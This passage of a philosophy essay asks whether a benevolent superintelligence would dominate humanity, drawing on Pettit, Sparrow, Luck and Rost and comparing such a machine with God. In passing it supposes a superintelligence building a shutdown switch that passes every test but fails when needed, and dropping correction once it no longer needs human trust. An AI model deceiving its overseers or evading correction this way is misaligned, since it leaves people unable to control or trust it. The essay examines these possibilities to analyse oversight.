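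The third premise depends on the claim that a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. Luck follows Pettit in calling interference arbitrary if the person subject to it does not control it, so even wise and well-meant interference can be arbitrary.

### A ruler that asks first

A friendly superintelligence might avoid domination by consulting people. Suppose it thinks that a fishing port should close its harbour for ten years so that the cod can recover. It explains why, but the port votes against the closure and the harbour stays open. Sparrow grants that this proposal has some merit, since an AI that carried out people's decisions would be more like a civil servant than a king. But he says that power is compatible with liberty only if it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must justify themselves in terms that citizens accept, and must lose power if they fail.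 The final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. The port could not overthrow a superintelligence, so its harbour stays open only because the superintelligence chose to respect the vote.

Governments rule through other people, so citizens can sometimes bring one down even if they could not defeat its army. A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, clerks who will keep the records and engineers who will run the power stations, and many dictators have fallen when enough of these people stopped obeying. A superintelligence with its own machines might need nobody's obedience. Sparrow does not make this point, but it supports him, because it explains why comparing a superintelligence to a powerful state understates the problem.

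Sparrow also considers a superintelligence that would certainly never turn against people because it would never want to. He thinks it would still dominate them, since it could harm them if it wanted to. To preserve freedom, he says, it would have to be *unable* to act against humanity's interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose this limit. Fixing its motives permanently would also be risky, because its idea of what is good for people might differ from their own.

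His last argument uses Pettit's eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without bowing or flattering, even if some are rich and others poor. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies Pettit's account of liberty to AI, cites his example of someone who heaps praise on a belligerent spouse to avoid an outburst. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence in the same way, as dogs and cats work to please their owners. This is less convincing than his point about overthrow. A truly benevolent superintelligence would not punish anyone for failing to flatter it, so people would pander only if they doubted its benevolence. They might well doubt it, but the port could not remove its ruler even if nobody did.

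Making a superintelligence obedient instead of friendly would not secure people's freedom. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that people who controlled an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity could take control of everyone else in whatever way they preferred. Most people would then have human masters, who are often less kind than the superintelligence in Sparrow's example.

### Whether unused power takes freedom away

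Some philosophers would reject Sparrow's argument at an earlier step, because they deny that unused power makes people unfree. *Digital Domination* mentions critics such as Carter who prefer to define freedom as the absence of interference. On that view, a superintelligence that leaves the harbour open has left the port free. These critics still have a reason to care about power, because it makes interference more likely. Suppose a superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning hostile or falling under the control of someone hostile, and that nobody could stop it afterwards. The chance of this happening within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Bad governments can do terrible things too, but people have often managed to remove them, which would be impossible with this superintelligence.

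Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) restates the republican view that any domination reduces a person's freedom to some extent, and discusses a challenge from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. Kolodny sympathises with much in republicanism but thinks the real evil is a related one, roughly that of ranking below another person. It is unclear whether a machine could wrong people in this way. Villagers who live under a dam depend on it for their lives, but the dam does not outrank them. A superintelligence is more like a person than a dam is, because it makes decisions about people, though it might have no interest in rank. If Kolodny is right, people in the port might have more to fear from the company that owns the superintelligence than from the superintelligence.

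### Whether the same argument counts against God

Luck replaces "a friendly superintelligence" in Sparrow's third premise with "God". The conclusion then becomes that people should not want God to exist. He expects this to trouble people who hope that God exists, whether or not they believe it, whom he calls pro-theists. He also points out that Pettit himself once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain an ideal republic, since human officials are so easy to corrupt.

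Luck follows the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who defines God as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free being. Swinburne argues that such a being must also be perfectly good, because it would know which action was best and no irrational impulse would stop it from taking that action. This God could intervene in the world but might never do so. Luck does not mean the God of any particular scripture, such as the God of the Book of Job, who plays a part in the deaths of Job's children and so interferes with people who have no say in the matter.

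Luck then looks for a difference that would let a pro-theist accept Sparrow's argument about AI but reject the argument about God. God's goodness does not provide one, since Sparrow says that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Consultation does not provide one either. God might ask people what they thought before sending a flood, but they could not remove God from power if they disliked the decision. People also cannot look God in the eye as an equal.

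Sparrow suspects that a machine designed to be incapable of wanting to harm people would not be a genuine agent, and so would not be truly intelligent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun but are still agents. Theologians do not usually deny that God is an agent, even though a perfectly good God could not have immoral desires. So a superintelligence that could never want to harm people might also be a genuine agent.

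Luck does not discuss a possible difference between God and a superintelligence. Sparrow says that people could be free alongside a superintelligence that was unable to act against their interests. Swinburne's God cannot do wrong, whereas the goodness of a superintelligence would depend on whether its builders succeeded. A pro-theist could therefore say that God comes much closer to meeting Sparrow's condition than any machine would. Luck can reply that Pettit's test is whether people control the power over them, and they don't control God, however good God must be. The parallel is therefore strong under Pettit's definition of domination and weaker under Sparrow's condition.

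The comparison with God also concerns only what people should want to exist, since nobody has to decide whether to create God. Someone might be delighted to discover that a wise and gentle power had always watched over the world, and still think that a company had no right to create one. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that prominent researchers consider it impermissible to develop superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent. A pro-theist can agree with them. Some atheists say they would hate to live under an all-powerful God, so the comparison gives them no reason to reject Sparrow's argument.

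### Luck's case for being dominated

Luck himself rejects the first premise. He imagines a future in which a friendly superintelligence cannot act against humanity's interests. New technologies make people decadent and fearful, and to protect their luxuries they attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one, eventually destroying or dominating all other sentient life. In a second version, the superintelligence *can* act against humanity's interests, and it stops the attacks. Luck thinks this future is clearly better, even though its superintelligence dominates people. He concludes that people should want what he calls optimal freedom rather than as much freedom as possible. Optimal freedom is as much as they can have while something exists that would interfere with them whenever that was right.

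Luck adds that preventing harm does not always justify interference. It would be right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but wrong to stop one from scolding a child a little too harshly. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents unavoidably dominate their children and should do so as little as possible, because children need care and intimacy that nobody could give them without such power. Luck uses this example to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that adults are like children.

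The cigarette example doesn't fully support Luck's argument. A police officer can stop the parent, and in a decent state the courts and voters can stop the police officer, so the parent faces interference without domination. This works for most wrongs because someone else can usually control whoever intervenes. It fails only when everyone who could exercise control is party to the wrong, as in Luck's story about the aliens. Such situations are realistic. In many countries a majority of voters have accepted slavery, and most people today eat meat from animals that suffer a great deal and have no vote. If humanity as a whole is doing something terrible, no human institution will reliably stop it, and Luck is right that an outside power might.

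However, the outside power would also decide which human practices were terrible. Luck's two futures are easy to compare because he has told the reader that the attack is wrong. The people in the story presumably think it is a necessary act of self-defence, and a mistaken intervention by their superintelligence would look the same to them as a correct one. Gheaus's children grow up and can eventually judge how well their parents treated them, but people ruled by a superintelligence might never be able to judge how well it treated them.

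Luck is not particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call his approach "highly problematic" if people grasp how the superintelligence works and even more so if they do not. Their second point seems right. A pro-theist who does not understand God's mind can still rely on God being good by definition, but someone who does not understand a machine has no such guarantee. In an essay on Plato's view of religion and the Pope's view of AI, Kaebnick, the director of research at the Hastings Center for Bioethics, warns against blindly accepting religion or AI. He contrasts blindness with understanding, and acceptance with good regulation. If people could neither understand nor regulate a superintelligence, they could only accept it blindly or refuse to build it.

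### Whether a superintelligence could bind itself

A superintelligence that cared about freedom might try to give up its power over people. Rost imagines a similar case, in which a superintelligence has a limited public role, such as monitoring threats to human survival, and human institutions can suspend or dissolve it. It would have to accept limits that it was able to overcome. Rost finds three ways it might stay within them. It might value the limits for their own sake, which assumes that someone has solved the problem of giving it the right values. Its design might make evasion impossible however clever it was, but no one has shown how to design it that way. Or it might lack the ability to evade the limits, but then it would not be the superintelligence in question.

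Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the superintelligence might conclude from its own reasoning that it should accept correction, because it would govern better if people trusted it. This would be welcome, but it would not end domination in Pettit's sense, because the superintelligence could stop accepting correction when it no longer needed people's trust.

A superintelligence that promised to respect the port's votes would still be able to close the harbour, just as a man who promises his brother that he will stop drinking is still able to drink. The man could give his brother the only key to the cellar. The superintelligence would have to build something that could stop it and put people in charge of it. They would then need to know that it worked, and the only expert able to check would be the superintelligence. If it wanted to deceive them, it could build a switch that worked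 in every test but failed when they needed it.

A superintelligence's promise not to interfere might make people somewhat freer, since Pettit holds that domination comes in degrees. *Digital Domination* quotes his remark that freedom requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without consequences. If breaking its promise would have bad consequences for the superintelligence, people are a little freer. For example, they might refuse to run the factories it depends on. This protection would shrink as the superintelligence came to need people less.

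Rost doubts that better institutions could solve the problem. When a central bank misuses its independence, legislators can change its mandate because they understand enough about inflation to see what has gone wrong. But when domination comes from a gap in ability, replacing officials or rewriting rules would not remove it, and a legal right to overrule the superintelligence is of little use without the practical ability to do so. Rost concludes that political philosophy needs new theory for this case, since Pettit assumed that rulers and citizens have roughly similar minds.

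Several superintelligences with different aims might check one another, and Rost allows that this would change the analysis. Such a balance could make people safer without giving them control. Small countries have sometimes survived because two empires each refused to let the other take them, but those countries had little control over their situation.

### Private freedom under a benevolent ruler

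Most people already have little political power. One reader, commenting on a post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that they could still live more freely under a benevolent emperor than they do now. The post favours handing over decisions to AI systems if they are reliably wise and virtuous. The reader agrees that this could be good under ideal conditions, and distinguishes control over one's own life from humanity's control over its future. A baker whose vote has never decided an election may still choose her husband, religion and working hours. If a superintelligence left her those choices and stopped her landlord from bullying her, she would have more control over her own life.

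This argument rightly includes private bullying. Sparrow compares humanity under a superintelligence to slaves and pets, but some people already live at the mercy of a violent husband or an employer who holds their passport. For them, a kind and distant ruler might be a great improvement even on Pettit's terms, because domination varies in intensity. It is much less clear that someone with a secure job in a decent democracy would gain.

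The baker would also lose her share of control over her government, which is tiny but as large as anyone else's, and which she can combine with her neighbours' shares. The port's decision about its harbour is also a shared one, since no fisherman can make it alone. Rost mentions a principle that covers such cases, that self-government has value even where someone else would govern better. Another reader of the Forethought newsletter quotes the Chinese philosopher Chuang Tzu on the marsh pheasant, which walks ten steps for a bite of food and a hundred for a drink, but would not want to live in a cage even if its keeper treated it like a king.

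Two philosophers at Cambridge, Price and Vold, ask whether people want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo". They count it as progress that people are no longer free to keep slaves, put children to work in factories, or smoke in restaurants. A superintelligence with good values might go further and prevent people from favouring their own group, perhaps so skilfully that they never noticed. But people argued about slavery, child labour and smoking for years, and those who lost the argument knew they had lost. In the zoo, people would get better rules without the argument, and would not understand why the rules were better.

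Private freedom might also shrink without any interference. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes an AI far more intelligent than today's that offers to relieve people of tiring decisions. People might accept gladly, as they already trade liberty for convenience. They would then gradually lose the ability to decide what to buy, how to vote and what to do with their lives. If so, the distinction between personal and political freedom is unstable. A baker who lets a superintelligence choose her husband and her working hours has nobody to blame for her loss of autonomy, and she will probably be unable to join a campaign to regain political control.

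### A God who watches and a machine that intervenes

Persson and Savulescu compared the God Machine with God before Luck did, asking why people who are comfortable with an all-knowing and all-powerful God recoil from the machine. The machine might seem to violate people's privacy by knowing their thoughts. But God would know their thoughts too, and Persson and Savulescu say that nobody complains of that. If people had a right to privacy, an all-knowing God would violate it and so could not be perfectly good. They suggest that people may have no such right, in which case the machine does not violate it.

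People do sometimes object to being watched by God. In his autobiography, Jean-Paul Sartre recalls that as a boy he burned a rug while playing with matches and was hiding the damage when he felt God looking at him. The intrusion enraged him. Most believers don't share his reaction, but they usually think of God as a creator who loves them and tells nobody what he sees. The God Machine has engineers, and someone who would willingly confess everything to God might not want engineers to know the same things. This would matter less with a superintelligence that no human controlled, which may be one reason people compare such a machine with God.

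God could also block a decision to torture a child, but does not. Persson and Savulescu think this difference favours the machine, because no right to autonomy covers such acts. They consider the reply that God is incorruptible while a machine might malfunction. They answer that there is reason to doubt the goodness of a God who lets people torture children, and that such a God would presumably not stop a fanatic from destroying humanity either. They conclude that the machine might be more reliable than God.

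This answer may weaken a believer's trust in God, but it gives no reason to trust the machine. Harris argues for particular caution about the machine because any machine able to tell grave wrongs from other acts would have to think for itself, and could not just follow its makers' programme. It might decide that the pleasures of the eye and the flesh lead people into temptation, and then engineer all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure, without their ever knowing what they had missed. Persson and Savulescu could reply that their machine is only allowed to block certain decisions. A superintelligence would have no such narrow task, so Harris's worry applies to it more strongly.

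The comparison with God may also affect people's judgement without giving them reasons. Luck cites a 2023 study which found that thinking about God makes people more willing to accept AI in decision-making, and takes this as a sign of a promising connection. The result could equally mean that the comparison leads people to transfer their trust in God to AI without good reason.

### Ivan Karamazov and Milton's God

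Harris thinks the God Machine is "a million times worse than Milton's God", who lets people do evil for the sake of their freedom. Persson and Savulescu answer him with Ivan Karamazov's story of the abused little girl, and Ivan's argument is more convincing in her case. In *Paradise Lost*, God explains that he could take no pleasure in forced obedience. This is a good reason to let Adam and Eve decide whether to eat a piece of fruit, but a much worse reason to let a father beat his daughter, because she suffers for his freedom and gets nothing in return. People could still be sincerely kind, faithful or devout under the God Machine, so God would lose very little of what he says he wants.

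Ivan Karamazov's argument is risky to cite in defense of a benevolent ruler, because in the next chapter he tells his brother a story in which Christ returns to earth in sixteenth-century Seville and the Grand Inquisitor has him arrested. The Inquisitor explains that freedom only made people miserable, so the Church has relieved them of it for their own happiness. He allows his flock to sin but takes from them the burden of deciding for themselves. The God Machine, by contrast, prevents atrocities and leaves people to run their own lives. The Inquisitor is much more like the superintelligence that offers people relief from decisions, or the one that arranges their lives so well that they don't notice the limits on their freedom. Ivan's argument about the girl supports a power that stops torture, but not one that governs everything else.

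### What becomes of the argument from Ultimate Harm

A superintelligence might seem to remove Sparrow's bootstrapping problem, because it need not share the moral faults of the people who would otherwise run an enhancement programme. Price and Vold make the related point that machines far more powerful than people should also be ethically better than people.

The problem would then return at an earlier stage, because someone has to build the superintelligence. Price and Vold call this the "getting started" problem. People would have to tell the machine what to aim at, although they disagree about it and easily ignore the suffering of strangers. The difficulty may be smaller in this form, because people can often recognise fairness that they don't practise. Football supporters who shout for every penalty can still tell an honest referee from a bribed one. But a commenter on the Forethought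 post points out that there is no agreed test of moral truth, so people could not easily confirm that a machine had better judgement than theirs on questions that divide them.

A superintelligence that could be trusted to enhance people would also weaken the reason for enhancing them. Persson and Savulescu say that moral bioenhancement may be necessary to avert the disasters that threaten humanity. They were not writing about superintelligence, so what follows is an inference from their argument. A machine able to improve the character of eight billion people safely could presumably also guard nuclear warheads, find a secret laboratory, and design a vaccine within days of an outbreak. If so, humanity could avoid Ultimate Harm without changing anyone's motives. If no such machine exists, fallible people have to run the enhancement programme, and the bootstrapping problem remains.

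Harris's complaint that Persson and Savulescu had retreated from ensuring safety to improving motives supports using guards to prevent harm. A guard can come closer to guaranteeing safety than a stronger motive can, because it also works on people whose motives are still terrible. Persson and Savulescu already approve of stopping terrorist attacks in advance.

Defenders of moral bioenhancement could reply that some dangers, such as climate change, come from apathy rather than malice and can't be prevented by arresting people. But a superintelligence might prevent climate change another way, for instance by inventing energy so cheap that even selfish people would stop burning coal. Defenders could also point out that a superintelligence might cause Ultimate Harm itself, so the people who build and control it need to be good. This seems to be the best remaining version of the urgency argument,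 but it concerns a few thousand people at most, and a drug for them would have to arrive before the superintelligence did. Persson and Savulescu have conceded that moral bioenhancement might take too long even for the dangers they had in mind.

None of this affects the case for enhancement that people choose. Smith, in Douglas's example, wants to be rid of his bad temper, and his reasons do not depend on whether the world is protected from nuclear war. He might even be more inclined to take his pill in a safe world, where he could consider what sort of man he wanted to be without the threat of catastrophe.

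### Guarding the laboratory or changing the scientist

A superintelligence that wanted to prevent a plague could block people from making one or change them so they don't want to. Suppose Lena, a microbiologist, plans to build a deadlier form of smallpox. If the superintelligence guards the laboratory, the equipment won't run and the police arrive. If it changes her character instead, she loses interest in the plan and goes back to her work on yeast.

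Guarding does not alter Lena's mind. It stops her from carrying out one action, but she can still choose it, be angry at the guard and argue that it should not exist. It also affects few people, since almost nobody orders smallpox, whereas a reshaping programme would have to reach everyone who might become like Lena. And it interferes later than the God Machine, which would have changed her mind before she placed the order.

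The most important difference between guarding people and reshaping them may be that guarding leaves more evidence of the superintelligence's mistakes. Scientists will protest if it wrongly blocks a harmless vaccine experiment, but not if it removes their wish to do the experiment. Their silence would not show that the change was right, just as gratitude engineered by an enhancer proves nothing about the enhancement. Even a superintelligence with excellent intentions would have a reason to prefer guarding, since it would learn more about its own errors.

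Reshaping people has one advantage for freedom over guarding them, which is that the superintelligence could eventually withdraw. A guard has to stay as long as there are people like Lena, probably for ever. People who had become wise and gentle might no longer need one, and the superintelligence could leave them alone, as parents do when their children grow up. This would matter a great deal to anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument. But the superintelligence would have to give up its power completely, and people who cared so much about being good that they no longer minded how they became good might never ask it to leave.

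On Pettit's account, a superintelligence that guards people leaves them no freer than one that rewrites their character, because a machine that could rewrite Lena's character dominates her even if it never does. Guarding is better for freedom only if the guard can do nothing else. Companies that make DNA to order already check many orders for dangerous sequences, and the screening software could not take over a government. Limited systems like this would make Ultimate Harm less likely without ruling it out, and people could still change the rules.

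It might be hard to keep such a guard limited. Rost describes three ways a capable system's mandate could grow. Legislatures that see how well it works might vote to give it more to do. It might exceed its powers in a crisis and win approval afterwards. The boundary of its task might also be unclear from the start, since preventing pandemics touches farming, travel and hospitals. Each extension could be democratic. The port might hand over its quarantine rules one year, then its hospital, then its fishing quotas, and find after thirty years that nobody there knew how to run them.
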